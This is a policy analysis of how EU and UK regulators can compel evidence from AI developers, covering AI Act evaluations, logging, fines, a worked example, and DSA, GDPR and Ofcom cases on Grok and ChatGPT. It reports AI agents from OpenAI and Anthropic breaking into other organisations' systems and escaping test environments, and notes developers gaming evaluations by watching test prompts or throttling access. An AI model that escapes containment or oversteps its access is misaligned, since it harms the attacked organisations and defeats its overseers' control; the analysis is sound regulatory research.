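Uuk approved of the list but wanted it to cover versions of a model without its safeguards. The final text does not mention such versions. The Commission could probably still get one that the developer's staff use, because employee-level access would include it. A developer might object that a version trained differently is a different model. Uuk also asked for the length of an evaluation to match the model's complexity and risk, but the final rules let the Commission decide the length.

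In perhaps the most unusual provision, the Commission may require a developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could read the test questions as they arrived and adjust the model before the testers had finished. Uuk welcomed the power for that reason. CCIA Europe replied that developers need logs for security, and that switching them off could conflict with the Act's cybersecurity duty and with other laws.

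The draft, as PPC Land quoted it, would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" such logging. Under the final text, it can order them only to "disable" it. CCIA Europe's objection still has some force, because if someone stole the Commission's login, the developer would have trouble finding out what the thief had done. The developer also could not check the Commission's account of a test against its own records. The Commission could reduce both problems by having the developer stop recording prompts and answers but keep recording who connected and when.

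The Implementing Regulation also covers information that a developer shares in real time or close to it, for instance through an API. The Commission decides how the sharing works and how long it lasts. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft did not let developers suggest safer methods, and the final text allows the Commission to invite such suggestions. This provision does not specify which data a developer must share, so a demand for a live feed of safety incidents, for example, would still need a basis in Article 91 or 92.

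### Who may test the model for the Commission

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list, hire them under the EU's spending rules or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Article 92 expressly allows appointments from the panel, although CCIA Europe objected that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models.

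The experts must be independent of AI developers. In judging this, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier evaluations the expert has done for it, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A body such as METR, which accepted free API credits from OpenAI, would have to explain why it should still count as independent.

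Both sides won changes to the draft. Uuk had pointed out that experts did not have to declare their interests. The final text requires a declaration, which must also cover relevant circumstances of close family members. CCIA Europe had complained that developers could not object to an expert. They may now submit reasoned observations, but the Commission may end the appointment only if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not qualify. The clause setting this condition refers to the wrong paragraph, apparently because of a drafting error.

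The rules remain looser than those for medicines. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Because so few people can evaluate AI models, he did not want an equally strict rule immediately and proposed letting specialists move straight from developers until August 2028. He also wanted to bar evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after an appointment, but the final rules contain no such ban.

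### Measures, commitments and interim orders

Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It can have a developer correct a breach of Article 53 or 54, which contain the basic duties and the rules on EU representatives. It can require steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the legal term is "request", a developer that does not comply risks a fine.

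The AI Office can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation but, on a literal reading, can take the model off the market without one. A withdrawal without any testing would be hard to defend as necessary and appropriate, so the AI Office will probably want an evaluation in either case. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights from the EU's general law on product checks, including a right to be heard.

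Structured dialogue matters most at this stage because it can end the case. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A settlement may get a fault fixed faster than a fine would, if the commitments are specific enough to check.

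The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. CCIA Europe argued that the Act does not give the Commission this power and that using it could disrupt every product built on the model. Uuk supported the power and wanted it to continue after proceedings open. The Commission kept the power but did not extend it past that point.

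CCIA Europe's argument looks serious. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Act authorises the Commission only to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among its grounds for a fine. The Commission may face less legal risk if it uses Article 93 to request a restriction, even when it needs to act quickly.

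### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission can use all its evidence-gathering powers before it opens proceedings. If it then intends to impose a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can ask for more time before the deadline passes. The draft allowed at least 14 days, while CCIA Europe wanted four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases.

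The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in total, the length of a short book. CCIA Europe tried to have the page limit softened but failed. Test data can go in annexes, which do not count toward the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The formatting rules come from an older kind of inquiry. A developer that replies on paper must print on one side only and may not staple the pages.

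Other rules on sending evidence are also poorly suited to AI models. The Commission treats a file as not received if it contains viruses or other malware, but the best evidence of a model's hacking ability may be working malware that the model wrote. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow time to correct it, so the two sides would need to agree on a safe way to hand over such a file.

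After the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and even they cannot see the Commission's internal documents or, in exceptional cases, some others. Because the developer's employees may not see the unredacted file, the engineers who know the model best may have to rely on an outside expert's advice about the evidence. The Commission can also disclose material that its owner considers confidential, but it must first allow a week for objections.

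The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time while the EU courts review the Commission's decision. CCIA Europe wanted investigative steps to pause the five-year period instead of restarting it, but the Commission kept the restart. Once a decision to impose a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

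### How large the fines can be

Article 101 caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The same limits apply to breaking the Act's rules on models, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a measure under Article 93. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

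Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such figure. It may come from the Act's general penalty rules, where that ceiling applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, so 1% would be a little over €3 billion. A lower ceiling would have given a developer with something to hide a reason to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

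The Commission must set the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and must take account of any commitments the developer has made, including under the EU's code of practice. The fine for refusing a request could therefore still be much lower than the fine for a dangerous model.

The Commission would probably have trouble imposing daily fines on a developer that withholds a model. A daily fine that runs until a company complies puts more pressure on a stalling developer than a single fine years later. Article 101 and the Implementing Regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them, how, or up to what amount. The final regulation does not set this out either.

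### The AI Office's new powers over AI systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main effect on the AI Office was to extend the office's responsibilities from models to many of the products built on them, which the Act calls AI systems. Under the amended Article 75, the office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI systems provided by police forces, border agencies or financial institutions.

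The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI builds it on its own models. A national authority generally supervises an assistant that an unrelated company builds on an OpenAI model. If that authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Within 30 days, the office must then supply any information it considers relevant.

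For AI systems, the law does distinguish between simple requests and decisions, which probably explains some of the confusion about Article 91. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, a simple request must mention the fines for incorrect or misleading information. A request made by decision must also mention the fines for incomplete information and the company's right to go to court. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the member states had exempted companies from answering simple requests, but that companies could still be fined for distorted data.

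In cases about AI systems, the AI Office can also inspect a company remotely or on its premises, and *Article 75c* expressly provides for periodic penalty payments. Articles 91 to 93 provide for neither, so the office has some stronger tools for investigating a chatbot than for investigating the model inside it. Most duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, so until then the office's cases about AI systems will mostly concern banned practices and transparency, such as whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to an AI.

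### A worked example

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion releases a model with systemic risk in the EU in January 2027. In March, researchers show that the model gives detailed help with a biological weapon if the conversation goes on long enough. Thirty-five members of the Scientific Panel vote for an alert. The AI Office decides within two weeks to act, informs the AI Board and invites the developer to a structured dialogue. The Office's engineers learn that the developer has changed the safety filter twice since January and has its own tests of long conversations.

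In April the Commission sends a request for information, giving the developer four weeks to supply the version history, the risk assessment and the raw transcripts of those tests. The developer supplies the first two but sends a two-page summary instead of the transcripts. It already risks a fine for this incomplete answer if it left the transcripts out deliberately or through negligence.

The AI Office consults the AI Board, and in June the Commission adopts a decision demanding access within 15 working days. The developer must provide an API to the model with and without the filter, allow 20 prompts a second, and stop recording the test prompts. The Commission appoints two experts from the panel, who plan 10,000 conversations of 20 prompts each. At 20 prompts a second, the test would take less than three hours. The developer provides the API on time but limits it to one prompt a minute,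 so the test would take more than four months. The Commission objects that the limit materially impedes the evaluation, and the developer removes it six weeks later.

The experts find that the filter fails in 4% of long conversations. In another structured dialogue, the developer offers to improve it but will not agree to a pass mark for a retest. If the developer had made a better offer, the Commission could have made it binding and ended the case. Instead, the Commission uses Article 93 to require, within a month, a filter that passes the experts' test, and the developer delivers one.

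The Commission still opens proceedings over the missing transcripts and the six-week delay. Its preliminary findings accuse the developer of giving incomplete information and failing to provide proper access. The developer has 21 days to reply and argues that it limited the API for security reasons. The Commission rejects this argument because the developer raised no security concern when it received the decision.

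The maximum fine is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. With the lower figure in Christoph's article, it would have been €200 million. The Commission might impose about €80 million, because the delay was fairly short and the developer fixed the filter. For a developer with a turnover of €300 million, 3% would be only €9 million, so the €15 million ceiling would apply, equal to 5% of its turnover. Either company could appeal, but the Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

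## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

By early December 2026, the AI Office had used only its mildest power, requesting information. It sent a first round of requests to more than 30 developers in August and a second in November to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model and had fined nobody under the AI Act's rules on models.

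### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer for developers and so probably saw the letters. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers that week. A law firm's note on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be wrong because Virkkunen had confirmed them three days earlier.

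In one group of requests, about security, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should work because assessing such advanced models takes expertise and enough time. Judging by her descriptions, most of the questions were about a company's practices, and few were about how a particular model behaves.

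The other group concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. A missing summary is about the easiest breach of the Act to prove, because anyone can check whether the company has published one, whereas judging whether a developer protects its model weights properly takes a security engineer.

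Sources disagree about how many companies received questions. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 received the copyright questions. Virkkunen told TVN24 that about 10 companies received the security questions and about 20 the copyright ones. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions on the two subjects combined. The figure of more than 30 therefore probably covers both groups.

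The Commission has not published a list of recipients. In August Virkkunen said only that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close dialogue with them. On 9 October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

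According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a developer, because answering a request under Article 91 is compulsory. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission can fine a company only if it ignores two requests. The Act does not require a second request, though sending one would let the Commission rebut any complaint that it gave no warning.

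Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies that received the security questions had answered by 9 November (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Diário de Notícias). She did not say how the copyright group had responded. The AI Office has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These could matter a good deal, because an employee may know what the company's official answer left out.

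### From private briefings to formal questions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before going public and would report more. The AI Office could not yet compel anything, because its powers took effect on 2 August. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

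The companies then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews. Constantin (2026) relayed this account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not independently verified it. It is plausible, because Virkkunen later publicly made much the same complaint about the companies' incident reports.

Virkkunen discussed the requests in two speeches in October. On 9 October she opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission had called to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. According to Constantin, she told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models worldwide. She said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia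 indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

On 14 October, in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. She named no company, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico took the Dublin speech as confirmation. "Investigating" is fair if it means that officials were looking into the incidents, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. In remarks that ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported in November, Virkkunen herself treated an investigation as a possible later step.

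The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, fourteen weeks after the officials spoke of their briefings. According to Diário de Notícias, it asked how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

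These questions come much closer to model-level evidence than the August ones. Their timing is less certain than Virkkunen's precise date suggests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked about the incidents in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) counts two requests to each company. The August and November letters would account for both, so any contact in October was probably informal.

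Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing. This limits what any regulator can learn from written questions, because a developer can answer truthfully and still omit an incident it never noticed. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office would need server logs or reports from attacked organisations to find incidents that a developer has missed.

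### Does the Act reach a model that is still being tested?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that other EU law still applies to such work. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

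Some lawyers conclude that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico. On this view, the AI Office has no jurisdiction over what an unreleased model does in a test, even if the test goes wrong. Four members of the European Parliament read the law similarly but want it changed. In September, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), they said that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing and leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. One of them, Brando Benifei, was a principal architect of the Act, so a developer's lawyers would surely quote him. But he also maintains that the Act anticipated incidents in which developers lose control of AI agents.

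Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act can apply to any developer from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

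The exemption has no exception for tests with harmful effects, which is a difficulty for the Commission. It does have one for real-world testing, but such testing means a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and verify that a system complies with the Act. An agent's escape fits that definition badly because it is not a planned trial and nobody approved it.

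The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from the development, release and use of their most capable models. The duty to address risks from development would have little effect if it began only after development had ended. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that the Act's definition of these excludes unreleased research models.

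The answer may therefore differ from one model to another. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which makes it the hardest case for the Commission. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, it could not rely on an exemption for work done before release. The answer to the November question about which models had caused the incidents may settle more of this dispute than the legal arguments. The companies could also object to a fine because the incidents happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines took effect.

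Even if the EU courts accept the Commission's reading, the AI Office could intervene only after a model had escaped and done some harm in Europe. It could not use the Act to inspect a risky internal test beforehand unless the model was already covered for another reason.

### The Commission's own test environments

The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. In September, the German trade site etailment relayed a Heise report that the Commission was building secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission would not say which versions it planned to test.

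In July the European Commission announced that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's research service would build a secure platform for testing AI for cybersecurity. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised the platform by the end of 2026. The Commission will also fund a broader European evaluation capacity to support the AI Office's regulatory work, and expects it to be operational in 2027.

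Agents broke out of their developers' test environments over the summer, which gives a regulator reason to want a secure environment of its own. It could also keep its test questions from the developer. But the Commission would need models to test there, and so far ENISA has obtained models by negotiation. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It received the OpenAI model within about a week of release, but access to Mythos took more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle. Boursorama reports that the US government had tightly restricted Mythos's distribution abroad.

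ENISA's tests are not evaluations under Article 92, and the Commission has not announced a decision compelling access to any model.

### Where the cases stood in December

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek says the replies had arrived on 24 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, described the same position on 6 December.

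The AI Office can gather evidence without opening formal proceedings. Opening them would be a step towards a fine, but it could also worsen relations with the US, whose president, Donald Trump, accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers report about their computing use and test results, because the strictest duties in the Act depend largely on companies' own declarations.

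If the November replies are insufficient, the AI Office could try to evaluate the models involved. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would first have to restore the deactivated main model. It could contest the demand by arguing that the Act never covered that model.

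## What can European and British platform, privacy and competition regulators compel?

European and British regulators could demand evidence about AI products before the AI Office had any powers. They rely on laws about online platforms, personal data and dominant technology companies. These laws apply to the service a company offers or the data it handles, so a regulator does not have to show that a model is general-purpose or carries systemic risk under the AI Act. However, the company it regulates may not be the one that built the model.

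### Powers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is strictest on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess the risks of their services every year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The risks include illegal content, harm to minors and damage to elections.

The Commission usually starts with a simple request for information. In May 2024 it gave the social media platform X nine days to answer questions about generative AI and X's content moderation staff. The Commission could fine X for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, 2024). If X did not reply, the Commission could repeat the request as a formal decision, and could impose periodic penalties if X missed the second deadline. The AI Act is stricter because developers must answer even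 the initial request.

If written answers are not enough, the Commission can interview people and inspect a company's premises. Inspectors can require staff to explain the company's algorithms, computer systems and data handling, and can record their answers. The Commission can also order access to databases and algorithms without a visit, appoint outside experts to help, and order a company to keep documents. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the main duties and 1% for giving false information or refusing an inspection.

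An order for access to "algorithms" could plausibly cover an AI model. But unlike the Commission's 2026 rules for the AI Office, the DSA does not mention weights or set minimum speeds for access, so a platform would find it easier to dispute what it must provide.

The Commission has used the DSA often but has issued few fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counted more than a dozen proceedings and 20 preliminary findings of a breach by early December 2026. The Commission had fined three companies: the online shops AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and X (€120 million). None of the fines concerned a chatbot.

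### The EU's investigation of Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an Elon Musk company that bought X in March 2025 and is now called SpaceXAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok remove the clothes from photos of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which spread on X.

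The Commission had been asking X about generative AI for almost two years by then. In March 2024 it questioned X, five other platforms and two search engines about the technology's risks, according to IAPP's *European Commission requests information from multiple VLOPs, VLOSEs under DSA* (2024). In January 2025, as part of an investigation it opened in 2023, it demanded X's internal documents on its recommender system, which chooses the posts users see. Silicon Republic's *EU demands internal documents from X over DSA probe* (2025) reports that it also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, to study content moderation, and ordered X to preserve information about changes to the recommender system until the end of that year.

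The Commission made its first known request about Grok itself in September 2025, months before the sexual images became a scandal. According to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, the request covered antisemitic posts that Grok's account on X had published that summer. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation into Grok's output at that point.

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission extended the earlier preservation order, requiring X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, as GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports. The Commission said in a social media post that it had also sent X a detailed request about Grok and was reviewing the answers. A preservation order does not immediately give a regulator evidence, but it stops a company from routinely deleting test results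 and staff messages that the regulator may want later. It is less clear whether "data" includes old versions of the model.

The formal investigation began on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching Grok features that would critically affect those risks. The Commission also extended its 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* lists further requests, interviews and inspections as possible next steps, along with interim measures if X failed to make meaningful changes.

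Much of this case could be proved from documents without testing Grok, including whether X sent a risk assessment before launching a feature. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. If the Commission has obtained the staffing records, it can easily check that number. Working out whether better safeguards would have stopped the images is harder and would require access to the model and its filters.

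By December the case had reached no public conclusion. The European Commission's log of its DSA cases, updated on 6 November, listed no preliminary findings on Grok. Its only later entry for X records that the Commission accepted an action plan from the company in July. The plan probably concerned the €120 million fine from December 2025 for faults in advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and platform design. The Commission accepted a similar plan from Temu five months after fining it. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the Grok case as undecided. The preservation order expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it again.

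The log lists dates and types of action but not the staff who did the analysis, so it does not show what the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency contributed. In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents and API access to X's platform data, the kind of material the Centre's scientists specialise in. But the Commission has not announced that it obtained access to the model behind Grok.

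### Can the DSA reach the model behind a chatbot?

The DSA's strictest duties apply to X because it is a very large platform. The Commission has not designated Grok separately, so the Commission's case depends partly on how closely Grok is connected to X. Article 34 requires a platform to assess risks from its service and "related systems", a term the DSA does not define.

Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, argues that Grok may well be a related system. Users can open it inside X and post its images directly, and Musk announced in 2025 that xAI and X would combine their data, models and staff. If so, X's risk assessment has to cover how the chatbot and the model work, and X may have to change the model as one of its safeguards. Yaşar admits that the argument is uncertain, because the EU designed the DSA mainly for platforms that carry other people's content. Vergnolle,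 who is more confident, distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

The answer affects what evidence the Commission can justify demanding. If Grok is a related system, the Commission can link a demand for its filter settings or safety tests to X's duty to assess risks. If the DSA covers only the spread of images on X, a demand for Grok's training records is harder to defend, though the AI Office might get them under the AI Act. However, as Yaşar explains, a recital in the AI Act presumes that a model embedded in a very large platform meets the Act's risk duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. X could use that presumption to resist a second inquiry by the AI Office into the same risks.

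The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties will apply by January 2027, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission says it will have investigative powers over the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable".

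ChatGPT's DSA designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use it to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations involve no search, but argue that the chat function could count as a related system. Even if it does not, they think OpenAI's risk assessment can extend to training data and to how the model selects and ranks sources, because both affect the information users see. The second argument seems reasonable for a case about misleading news summaries. For a conversation about self-harm in which ChatGPT never searched the web, the Commission would depend much more on the related-system argument.

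The designation will also let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. They may find problems the Commission has not thought to ask about. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

The Commission can also apply the DSA to companies that distribute AI tools. When an EU ban on "nudifier" tools took effect in December 2026, the Commission sent requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they protect users, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. An app store may hold download figures and complaints that would help the Commission find small developers unknown to it.

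### Privacy law and the Italian ChatGPT case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to AI developers because their training material, their users' conversations and sometimes their models' answers contain personal data. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can audit a company, order it to provide any information the authority needs, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. These powers apply whether or not the company runs a large platform.

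Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to use these powers prominently against a chatbot. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. As conditions for ChatGPT's return, the Garante required OpenAI to explain how it used personal data, state a legal basis for training on it, let people object or have errors corrected, and introduce age checks. ChatGPT came back at the end of April.

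The inquiry continued for another year and a half. In a decision published in December 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had not told people enough about this, had not reported a data breach to the regulator, and had lacked age checks. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

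These findings contain little information about the model, and the Garante could establish most of them from OpenAI's records and by opening an account. The most revealing technical fact came from OpenAI's response to the demand about errors. OpenAI said that it could not at that time correct false statements about a person inside the model, and offered deletion instead. The Garante needed a specific demand to learn this, because a company's policy could promise users a right to correction that its technology could not deliver. The Garante got OpenAI to change the product within weeks by blocking the service, but a court overturned its fine.

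### What Ofcom can demand

In the UK, Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces rules on illegal content and child safety under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can send a company an information notice requiring any information Ofcom needs for that work. The company may have to "obtain or generate" the information, so it cannot refuse merely because no suitable document exists. Ofcom could, for instance, require a platform to count the images its filter blocked in May.

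Section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 also lets Ofcom require a company to arrange remote viewing of its algorithms in real time. Ofcom can also require the company to run a kind of test or demonstration that Ofcom specifies, while an authorised person watches the results in real time. Any such demand must be proportionate to its purpose. Ofcom can question more types of company than it can require to provide viewings or demonstrations, so a business that only supplies a platform's model might have to answer questions but not demonstrate the model.

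If Ofcom wanted to check whether a chatbot on a social network still undresses people in photos, it could require the company to process, for example, 500 photos of consenting adults with prompts that Ofcom's engineers reveal only once the session has begun. The engineers would see each answer as the system produced it, so the company could not leave out unfavourable ones, but the test would cover only the version running that day.

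Section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to obtain a "skilled person's" report on a regulated company where it considers this necessary to identify a possible breach, or to understand the risk that the company will commit a breach and how to reduce that risk. Such a report is useful when Ofcom lacks the expertise to do the work itself. The skilled person might be a security firm or an AI testing firm. Ofcom can appoint the expert or require the company to do so, and the company pays either way. The company must also help the expert, which could spare Ofcom disputes over individual files.

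Fines for refusing are generally limited to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Actual fines for not answering have been much smaller. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for ignoring a binding request and £700,000 for having no age checks. Ofcom can set a higher fine for a richer company. Giving false information can also be a crime, as can destroying information Ofcom has demanded or deliberately encrypting it so that Ofcom cannot understand it. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* explains when Ofcom might use each power.

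### What Ofcom obtained about Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, according to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent binding requests the following week. It could use these requests to obtain X's risk assessment. Every regulated platform has to write one but, as Ofcom explained in answer to a freedom of information request, does not have to submit it until Ofcom formally demands it.

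According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, last updated August 2026), its staff also tested X and the version of Grok on X in February and March, using Ofcom's own accounts and devices. This is the simplest kind of black-box access, and it does not depend on the company's cooperation. But X had announced restrictions on Grok in January, so the researchers may have tested a safer system than the one that caused the scandal.

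By October, Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that the evidence had exposed a fault in X's age checks that in some circumstances let unverified accounts see pornography. The fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that started the investigation. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom then set aside the child protection part of the case without making findings.

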